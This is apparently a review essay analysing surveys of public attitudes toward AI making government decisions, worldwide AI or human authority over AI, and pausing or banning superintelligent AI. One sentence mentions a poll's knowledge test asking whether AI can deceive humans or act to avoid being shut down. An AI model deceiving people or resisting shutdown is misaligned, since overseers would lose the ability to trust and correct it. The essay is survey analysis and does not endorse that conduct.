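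These results look more favourable to AI than the general surveys do. In a representative German survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. Perhaps people dislike the idea of AI in politics but find little to object to in a particular case, with a clear task and an official who can say no. Respondents in the experiments also faced an easier question, because each saw only one version and could rate the AI process as fair without preferring it to anything else.

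### How much weight should AI have?

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in Britain that treated authority as a matter of degree. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to inform and advise these people, and thought it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. They also thought AI added less to a decision's legitimacy than the human decision-makers did. They saw its contribution, like that of human experts, more in good results than in giving citizens a say or making the process fair.

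*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study, apparently this one, in which more than 60% approved of a model that gives AI 25% of the weight and politicians 75%. Even a quarter of the weight can give AI a lot of power. If the weights worked like votes, with 25 for the AI system and 75 for politicians, a proposal that the AI supported would need only 26 of the 75 politicians (35%) to pass, while one that it opposed would need 51 (68%). The AI could never pass anything alone, but it would decide every question on which politicians were fairly evenly divided.

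Respondents probably had something vaguer in mind, such as politicians taking AI's view seriously, in which case the 60% is evidence of support for assistance. If they meant a quarter of the votes, they were accepting a limited form of delegation. Majority support for that would be hard to reconcile with the Pickering survey, in which four in five Britons flatly reject AI decisions.

People sometimes prefer to limit human judgement. A British experiment on AI in permit applications found that more human involvement tended to make the process more acceptable, but respondents preferred officials to have limited discretion over parking permits.

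### Faster government and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested whether people who see the benefits of AI in public services also feel that they have lost something. They recruited 1,201 people in Britain through Prolific, and each read three short descriptions of government work, on tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each topic, respondents read a randomly chosen version that described humans doing the work, AI doing it faster and more cheaply, or the same AI benefits followed by one of three problems. The researchers excluded three people who failed both attention checks, which left 1,198 in the analysis.

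The problems came from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when a principal hands a task to an agent it can't fully supervise. In the dependency version, the state had laid off so many specialists that it could hardly go back. In the contestability version, people had little chance of getting a human to review a wrong decision. In the assessability version, nobody could find out how the AI reached its decisions.

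When respondents read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But their sense that people were losing control over government decisions also rose, by 0.36 points from 4.14.

The two results are compatible, because people can be pleased with fast tax refunds and still feel that anonymous forces are running things. But the human version described slow, tedious work with occasional mistakes, while the AI version described quick and accurate work, so the experiment doesn't show that AI itself raises trust. A description of well-run human offices might have raised it just as much. The loss of control is easier to attribute to AI, since better service alone would hardly make people feel less in control.

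Once respondents read about any of the three problems, trust fell below its level in the human version. The sense of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI. The text still described the benefits, but they no longer had much influence on respondents. But the descriptions of the problems were quite alarming. The tax version of the contestability problem, for example, ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". A more neutral account of the same facts would probably have had a smaller effect.

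Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which early gains make AI popular, governments use more of it, and the public discovers the problems only later. Their experiment supports both the early approval and the backlash once the problems become clear. It can't show that real governments will move from one to the other, because respondents read about finished situations and did not live through the change.

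### Where Americans want a human decision

The most recent large survey on the subject is a US survey that Rutgers ran between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Rutgers asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision.

More people would let AI assist with these decisions than make them, but support was still low. About 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI should have no part in it. Like the Germans in König's study, these Americans most often objected to AI being involved at all, and whether it advises or decides mattered less to them.

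These were decisions about individuals, which people may judge differently from laws. People can more easily imagine a computer rejecting their job application than what would change if AI set a budget. That might help explain why 41% of young likely voters told Rasmussen they would let AI control most policy, although that poll's age limit and wording were also very different.

Unfamiliarity does not explain the reluctance. Rutgers found that 72% of Americans had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46% over the same period. Almost half of daily users said they were worried about AI.

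### Could advice become delegation in practice?

AI can end up making most decisions even when the law requires a human to make every one. In the tax scenario from Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, this happens without anyone voting for it or announcing it. A human auditor officially signs each assessment, but after staff cuts the auditors receive far more AI-generated assessments than they can check, so they approve most of them unread. AI also handles the first round of objections, so a taxpayer has to go to court before a person looks at the case.

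This story is invented, and how often such cases occur will depend partly on whether officials defer to AI even when they have time to think. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments and did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice significantly more than a human expert's. They also looked for selective adherence, in which officials follow advice when it matches their stereotypes. They did not find it in the third experiment, with civil servants, and suggested that a recent scandal had made these officials more alert to discrimination by algorithms.

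This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that people don't obey a computer simply because it is a computer. But officials often follow human experts, so AI could still have a large say if they treat it the same way. The experiments also long predate current AI systems, and they tested individual judgements. An official who would reject a bad recommendation when considering it alone may miss it when it is the two-hundredth of the day.

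Public opinion might not be much of a check while this was happening. In the EU budget experiment, respondents rated how automated each process was on a five-point scale. Politicians alone scored 2.11, politicians passing AI's suggestions scored 4.16, and AI alone scored 4.52. So people saw the mixed process as highly automated, yet thought it about as fair as the human one. Approval by politicians seems to have been enough, even though respondents couldn't tell from the text how closely the politicians would examine the AI's suggestions.

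People object strongly when they learn that no human is really checking the AI's decisions, as they did to the contestability version, so their support depends largely on whether they find out. In the Rutgers survey, about three-quarters of Americans wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A job applicant would learn from such a notice that AI was involved, but not whether the manager who signed the rejection had read the application.

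People might also come to accept AI decisions gradually, by first getting used to AI advice. The surveys offer little evidence of this so far. In the British part of the Pickering survey, respondents who rated AI one point more beneficial on a seven-point scale scored 0.23 points higher on support for AI assistance but only 0.08 points higher on support for delegation, other things being equal. At that rate, if the average rating of AI's benefits rose from 4.29 to the maximum of 7, average support for delegation would rise from 1.40 to about 1.6. This estimate assumes that people who came to see AI as more beneficial would answer like those who already do, which may not be true. But it fits König's finding that optimism about AI matters much less for support for replacing politicians than for support for helping them.

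King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes research in which people worked under an algorithmic boss. Their views on AI in government decisions stayed the same whether the experience was good or bad. Expert commentary on AI's effects did shift their views in either direction, and the shift was still present days later.

AI advice could also make human decision-makers look worse. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment in which respondents rated, in random order, how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI in public-sector hiring. The political scientist Florian Stoeckel said that once people can imagine AI as an alternative, they may start to question whether humans always make the best decisions. A parliament that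 published AI's recommendation beside its own vote would invite that comparison each time, and politicians who often overruled advice that later proved right might find it hard to keep doing so.

If opposition grew once AI was making most of an office's decisions, it might come too late to restore human judgement. In Wuttke and colleagues' dependency version, the tax authority finds systematic errors in the assessments of self-employed people but no longer has anyone with the expertise to trace the cause. If voters demanded that humans take the work back, the government would first have to train people to do it.

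## Would people accept worldwide power held by AI, or over AI?

Two questions about worldwide power are easy to confuse. One is whether people would accept rule by an AI system with authority over every country. The other is whether they would accept human control of AI through a worldwide authority. Someone might support such human control because they fear rule by AI.

### An AI in command of the largest armies

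In the Heartland poll of likely voters under 40, Rasmussen Reports also told respondents that military conflicts "continue to rage", including in Ukraine. It then asked whether, if AI continues to improve, they would support putting an advanced AI system in command of "all of the world's largest militaries" so that fewer people would die in wars. In total, 56% were opposed (40% strongly and 16% somewhat), 35% were in favor (15% strongly and 20% moderately), and 9% were not sure. Strong opposition was higher than on either of the poll's other two AI proposals.

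An AI in command of these forces could overrule any government, because none could resist it by force. It would have this power even though it would not formally govern anyone by setting taxes or writing criminal law. Respondents probably didn't work out this implication in the time it takes to answer a poll.

The stated purpose probably raised support, because hardly anyone opposes fewer deaths. But an AI system designed only to minimise war deaths might order every invaded country to surrender immediately. Someone who said yes with Ukraine in mind might be appalled if the system ordered the Ukrainian army to lay down its weapons. Rasmussen also didn't specify who would build the system, whether governments could take back command, or why Russia and China would hand over their forces.

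Support fell from 40% among voters aged 18 to 24 to 30% among those aged 35 to 39, according to Rasmussen Reports. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 49% of conservatives were in favour, compared with 33% of moderates and 24% of liberals. This ideological split is more surprising, because American conservatives usually guard national sovereignty more closely than liberals do, and the proposal would take the US armed forces away from the president. Some conservatives may have imagined an American system commanding other countries' armies, or many respondents may have answered carelessly.

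All the respondents were American, so the poll doesn't show what people in other countries would accept, even though the AI would command their armies too.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, addressed the subject less directly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it. Respondents read that superhuman AI could, among other things, coordinate complex global systems better than human-led institutions. When asked about the risks, 65% called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop such AI. But the figure for each of the six risks listed, including human extinction, was between 61% and 66%, which suggests general unease about superhuman AI more than a considered view of each risk.

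### Whom do people trust to govern AI?

The evidence on human authority over AI is much better. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries. Across those countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

In India 89% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, but in Greece only 22% did. Among Americans, 44% trusted the United States and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%) a few months into a Republican presidency. In many other countries, trust was also related to party or to support for the governing coalition. The answers probably reflect people's opinions of their governments at least as much as any judgement of those governments' competence with AI.

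The closest thing to a world body that Poushter and colleagues asked about was the EU, which makes rules for many countries at once. In the median member country 54% trusted it to regulate AI, as did 48% in the median non-member country. Evidently many people can trust a regulator from outside their country, even when they have no vote in choosing its leaders.

Americans tend to trust experts more than politicians to oversee AI safeguards. *AI Governance*, by Fathom, a non-profit that takes no money from corporations, reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to make sure AI has proper safeguards, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Respondents could trust more than one group, so these figures don't show who they think should have the final say when experts and companies disagree. Independent experts also have no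 authority until someone gives it to them, and that would normally be elected officials, the group respondents trusted least.

Bryson Gillette asked people who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. For both superhuman AI and AI at the level of human experts, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth, but the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do put them first.

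Americans may have favoured international scientific organisations more for the word "scientific" than for the word "international", so the popularity of these organisations doesn't necessarily mean that Americans want an international authority. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options, which didn't mention science, included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

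"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose a form of governance picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. But people who trust none of these bodies, or who think that nobody should operate such systems, would naturally have chosen it too. If many respondents meant that, the survey is as much evidence of distrust as of support for partnerships.

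In the study, support for a multinational partnership rose with the importance respondents placed on monitoring the most capable AI. With other factors held constant, each extra point of importance on a ten-point scale was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and 12% higher odds of choosing the US government. Respondents who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were also more likely to choose the US government, but this concern had no detectable association with choosing a multinational partnership.

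### National or international rules

The best comparison across countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using a conjoint experiment. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

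Across the seven countries, people chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. The preferences for international over national rules and for governments over firms were only about a quarter as large, or roughly 3 points each. That slightly understates the preference, because in 43% of pairs both proposals were national or both were international, so this feature couldn't affect the choice. If the international proposal won a share $q$ of the other pairs, then

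$$0.57 \times (2q - 1) = 0.03$$

which gives $q \approx 0.53$. In a direct contest, then, international rules would beat national ones by about 53% to 47%. The same calculation for safety against innovation gives about 60% to 40%.

The preference for international rules also disappears in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement. The Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international ones. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so an authority that left out both countries would govern few of them. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers are responding to their country's competitive position, as people do in trade disputes.

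People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules made by governments to rules made by the technology firms themselves, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by the firms. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

The preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare. This makes sense, because a country that limits its own military AI gains little if its enemies don't do the same. Worry about war could lead one person to support a treaty and another to support Rasmussen's AI commander, though the two would give power to very different parties.

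About 39% of respondents failed a hard attention check hidden inside a question about news sources, but the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left these people out. A bigger limitation is that respondents were told only that the international rules would apply at the international level, with no mention of inspectors, penalties or what would happen to a country that refused to comply.

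### Joint projects and the price of cooperation

Fathom made the trade-off clearer by asking 2,036 people, in an online survey in late January and early February, to choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and full US control of its own AI development. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported that 49% chose coordination and 41% chose US control. Republicans were the only group that preferred national control.

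Most respondents also favoured slowing such AI until its risks are better understood. But they split almost evenly on whether to manage the slowdown through international coordination, and support fell further when the question specified that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions. A real treaty would require this in some form, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how Americans would react to one. But Fathom's question left out what other countries would give up in return, and including that might raise support.

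Other American polls show a similar tension. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 2,299 registered voters surveyed in March 2025 preferred stricter AI rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive. Most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI. An agreement that slowed both countries could satisfy these voters, but so could export controls aimed at China alone. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarises a Politico poll in which Americans were split on whether the country should slow down if that might mean falling behind.

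People's opinion of a joint project may depend on who else is in it. A "multinational partnership" could mean working with Canada and Japan, or it could include China. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 American citizens, only 10% thought US companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 53% thought they should not. For medical research, 39% were in favour of sharing. Americans evidently don't object to all scientific cooperation with China, but many make an exception for AI. (Companies sharing research is not the same as governments running a project together, and 36% were unsure about AI.)

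Two American pilot experiments, with 39 and 40 participants, produced much more favorable answers. Agreement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI averaged above 6 on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence of support for cooperation, because people would reject one country's sole control of nearly anything. Participants also preferred a joint international project to a competitive race, with average agreement between 5.6 and 6.1, but the word "race" makes the alternative sound reckless. Each experiment tested whether one way of presenting the issue would make people more cooperative, and neither found a significant effect. With so few participants, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

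### What surveys on world government add

Political scientists have studied a more ambitious form of worldwide authority, world government, in much more detail. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly chose which version of a world government each person read about. One version had no description. Another was democratic, with people worldwide represented through elections or other forms of participation. A third had power over global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth was both democratic and limited to global issues.

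| Version of world government | Support, all countries counting equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

When countries are weighted equally, a promise of democracy raised support by 19 points and a limit on powers raised it by 18. If the two safeguards had persuaded different people, support for the version with both would have been about 85%. It was only 69%, so they seem mostly to have persuaded the same people. Those people may have cared about both safeguards, or they may have disliked the bare phrase "world government" and felt better once they heard something pleasant about it. Testing an equally long but neutral description would have helped to separate these explanations.

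The descriptions also left out the less attractive parts of a world government. For example, respondents read that it would have "the right and the power" to deal with peace, but not that it might need an army or taxes.

Still, the support seems sincere. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) describes a list experiment by Fabre and colleagues on support for a global climate scheme that would cost rich countries money. Respondents reported only how many policies on a list they supported. Some lists included the climate scheme and others didn't, so the difference between the average counts shows support for the scheme without anyone revealing their own view. The researchers found no sign that people had exaggerated their support to look good. However, the experiment covered only the United States and four Western European countries, and a climate scheme is a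 much smaller step than a world government.

The United States was the only country in Ghassim and Pauli's study where no version won a majority. Support was generally higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. The version with both safeguards had 74% support in countries that Freedom House rates as partly free or not free, compared with 64% in free ones. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people may see such a government as a way to gain freedoms and reduce inequalities of power between countries.

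The phrase "global democracy" may do better among Americans. *International Poll*, by the world federalist campaign group WFM Canada, mentions an earlier study by Ghassim that found majority support for forms of global democracy in the United States and the United Kingdom. The idea of having representatives may appeal to people who are put off by the word "government".

### From a world government to a world AI

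Ghassim and Pauli did not mention AI, so their results don't predict how people would react to an AI system with the same powers. The results do suggest that no single percentage can measure support for worldwide AI authority, because changing a sentence or two in the description of a world government changed support for it by almost 20 points. Rasmussen's 35% likewise measures support for an AI commander described in one particular way, with a good purpose and no safeguards.

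A proposal could limit an AI system to climate policy or the enforcement of peace treaties, which might raise support, much as a similar limit did for a world government. But it would be harder to hold the system to that limit if it also commanded the armies that might be needed to enforce it.

Rule by AI is harder to combine with a promise of representation. An elected world parliament could appoint and dismiss an AI system, but then the parliament would hold the final authority. If the AI could ignore the parliament, voters would lose the say that made the democratic version attractive. The German experiments on the EU budget and wind power are consistent with this, since people felt that citizens had less say when AI made the proposals, even with human approval.

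The American figures may also be a poor guide to the rest of the world. Americans were the least receptive to a world government, so an AI with worldwide authority might be more popular elsewhere. But if people in weaker countries want a world government because it would give them more influence over the great powers, they might oppose an AI system built by one of those powers. In the median country of the Pew survey, only 37% trusted the United States even to regulate AI, and 27% trusted China.

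## Do people want superintelligent AI to be built?

Most American voters do not want companies to build superintelligent AI. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and found that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI that surpasses people at almost any task, including research, strategy and persuasion.

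Some of the 58% may object to the builders more than to the AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who would accept superintelligent AI from a public laboratory could still say no to a question about companies building it. The definition may also have increased opposition, since strategy and persuasion sound more threatening in a machine than medicine does. But leogao's smaller surveys found even more opposition, with 75% calling it a bad idea to build such AI.

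Most other polls ask about something close to this question, such as whether AI might destroy humanity or whether its development should slow down.

### A month of warnings

Several of these polls date from September 2026, when AI was in the news for alarming reasons. On 3 September, members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The following week, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then urged the leading US companies to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

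The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September and asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity eventually. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

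The 17% is surprisingly high. Even Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and is very worried, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%, which is far from almost certain. Some respondents may have picked the most dramatic answer without much thought. Harris and Trump voters chose it equally often, although they differed on whether there was at least a moderate risk. Careless answers could partly explain the equal shares, since we would expect them in both camps, but genuine pessimists may also be evenly spread.

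Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73% combines the 38% of Americans who were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's statement is easier to accept than Politico's, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a possibility they consider remote.

Fear for human survival can also be fear of how people will use AI, rather than of superintelligent AI itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Someone in the larger group might care more about keeping AI away from terrorists than about how intelligent it becomes.

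CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, but pessimism was more common overall. They also wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 wanted the government to prioritise human control. Labow reported that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to give human control high priority but disagreed much more about speed.

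### Slowing, pausing and banning

Many people who fear AI don't want to halt it. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of Americans saw such a risk but did not choose a pause ($63 - 48 = 15$). Some of them may have wanted a pause but didn't want to call today's AI good enough, perhaps because they hope a better system will cure a disease.

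When Quinnipiac offered four answers on what US companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% chose slowing down. A year earlier, 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

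| Poll | What respondents could choose | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose a pause, rated separately from other policies | 64% |
| Politico, 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Four answers, including slowing down | 30% |

The choice of answers probably explains a good part of the range, but not all of it, because the wordings and dates also differ. In the first poll, a person who mainly wants more caution can express this only by backing the cautious policies it lists, which include a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, the same person can choose to slow down. This also fits the CBS finding that Americans prefer slowing to stopping.

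In a September poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, 68% supported the Sanders and Casar bill and 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reported. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the bill would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced AI only until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Someone who cared only about the pause could still support the whole bill, so the 68% doesn't show how many people want superintelligent AI banned for good.

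The ban's scope is also unclear. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than being smarter than humans at nearly everything. AI systems already write software and solve research problems in mathematics, so a court might decide that the definition covers products people use every day. Voters who support the bill to prevent a future machine from taking over might not expect that it could also ban chatbots.

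### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

The Future of Life Institute's poll distinguishes people who would never accept superhuman AI from those who would accept it under certain conditions. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025, by text message and through an online panel. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI works on its own and matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI, which is close to superintelligent AI, significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

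| How should companies develop it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Not until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who said never with the 34% who wanted proof of safety first. Both groups oppose building superhuman AI today, so combining them is fair when the question is about current policy. But about two-thirds of respondents did not rule it out forever. If scientists agreed that a superhuman system was safe, the 34% should in principle accept it, and there would no longer be a majority against building it.

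The strength of this conditional support depends on what people would accept as proof. Some of the 34% may have chosen the answer because it sounds reasonable, without expecting the condition ever to be met, so their answer is effectively "never". Others may expect something like the trials a new medicine goes through, and about three-quarters of respondents supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals. A follow-up question about what would convince them could have distinguished the two groups.

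The institute also reported that only 5% supported the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", meaning they wanted companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible. About 11% more favoured developing superhuman AI through normal business processes, for a total of 16%. Companies already develop AI through business processes of some kind, so many of that 11% would probably say they support the status quo too. The 16% is therefore the better figure for how many accept current development, though it is still a small minority.

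### How the poll presented benefits and risks

Bryson Gillette told respondents that supporters of superhuman AI expect "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks", then asked them to rate six benefits as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to. This is more balanced than one might expect from a poll with a campaigning sponsor. Because respondents considered both sides before answering, their answers may also be less superficial than quick reactions to an unfamiliar term.

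The description was less balanced in places. It said many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks, but didn't mention researchers who expect a slower transition. It also said superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations". One of the six risks it listed was human extinction, which no benefit on the list could easily outweigh.

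Respondents found the benefits about as persuasive as the risks. Of those surveyed, 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, 66% thought the same of creating abundance, and 58% of ending disease, ageing and death. Similarly, 66% thought potential extinction was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% thought the same of AI becoming impossible to control. Since 67% and 66% add up to 133%, at least 33% of respondents thought both that scientific progress was a good reason to build it and that extinction was a good reason not to.

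For expert-level AI, the benefits were more persuasive. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop it for 83% of respondents, while no risk was a good reason against it for more than 64%. But 57% opposed developing it under current conditions, so many people apparently want the benefits and think they can wait.

Knowledge about AI seemed to increase opposition. Among respondents who knew most about what current AI can do, 72% opposed superhuman AI for now or forever, compared with 49% of those who knew least. But the knowledge test included questions on whether AI can already deceive humans or take steps to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured awareness of danger. The pattern reversed when respondents rated their own knowledge. More than half of the opponents said they had little or no knowledge of AI, while 36% of the supporters claimed advanced or expert knowledge.

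Some answers also contradict each other. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. At least 52% must therefore have supported that too, so at least 4% of these workers supported both. Some respondents perhaps agreed with most of what they read, which would also have inflated the 64% support for an immediate pause and the 73% for slow, heavily regulated development.

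### Do other pollsters find the same?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its results should be compared with those of organisations that don't. In a Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a non-profit that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so if anything it would have preferred more support for fast development.

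Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% of respondents to the same survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted the rules, at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and a US lead ($80 + 79 - 100 = 59$). For many Americans, caution evidently means building powerful AI under supervision, and they would be uncomfortable if a slowdown let another country overtake the United States.

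In December 2025, Fox News asked voters whether AI should be developed carefully to manage the risks or quickly to stay ahead of countries such as China. About 8 in 10 preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast. When Rutgers asked people to choose between two approaches to regulation, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

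*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group closer to the Future of Life Institute's position, also found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The two polls asked different questions, but Quinnipiac, which had no campaign to support, found just as much demand for safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's finding that people generally want caution is therefore credible. Support for a halt is less certain, because it was much lower in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls. Neither of those polls asked whether companies should never build superhuman AI, so the finding that 30% say "never" comes only from the Institute's poll, and the Institute is a campaigning organization.

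### Democrats, Republicans and age

Democrats are more cautious than Republicans in every recent poll that reports the difference, but the size of the gap varies a lot.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| Pause development (Politico, September 2026) | 58%* | 44%* |
| At least a moderate risk to humanity (Politico, September 2026) | 70%* | 60%* |
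| Support the Sanders and Casar bill (Data for Progress, September 2026) | 72% | 63% |
| Keep safety rules even if slower (Gallup) | 88% | 79% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71% | 66% |

An asterisk marks figures for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. These groups don't exactly match Democrats and Republicans.

Only the pause lacks majority support among Republicans or Trump voters. Trump voters were fairly evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing, even though Trump opposes slowing down and dismisses warnings about extinction. More surprisingly, 63% of Republicans supported a bill by two of the most left-wing members of Congress. Republican support might fall if the question named Sanders, or if Trump attacked the bill.

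AP-NORC and YouGov asked similar questions about speed, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points in AP-NORC's poll and 5 points in YouGov's. Republicans were 12 points less likely to say "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll than "too quickly" in YouGov's, while Democrats were only 5 points more likely. YouGov (2026) interviewed people about four months earlier, before the warnings in September, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have influenced Republicans since then. But the polls used different samples and wordings, so we can't tell from them whether opinion really changed.

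Caution about AI is not consistently related to age. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over, and Fox News found more support for a slower pace among voters under 30 than among those 65 and over. But in YouGov's poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older people. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, supporters of superhuman AI were unusually young, and two-thirds were men. Young people may be more divided, with more enthusiasts and more people who fear for their careers.

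### Has opposition grown since 2023?

Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a consumer advocacy group's collection of poll results, lists a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needs to slow down. The difference could easily come from the questions rather than a fall in support, because voters in the 2023 poll stated a preference, while members of the public in the 2026 poll responded to a statement.

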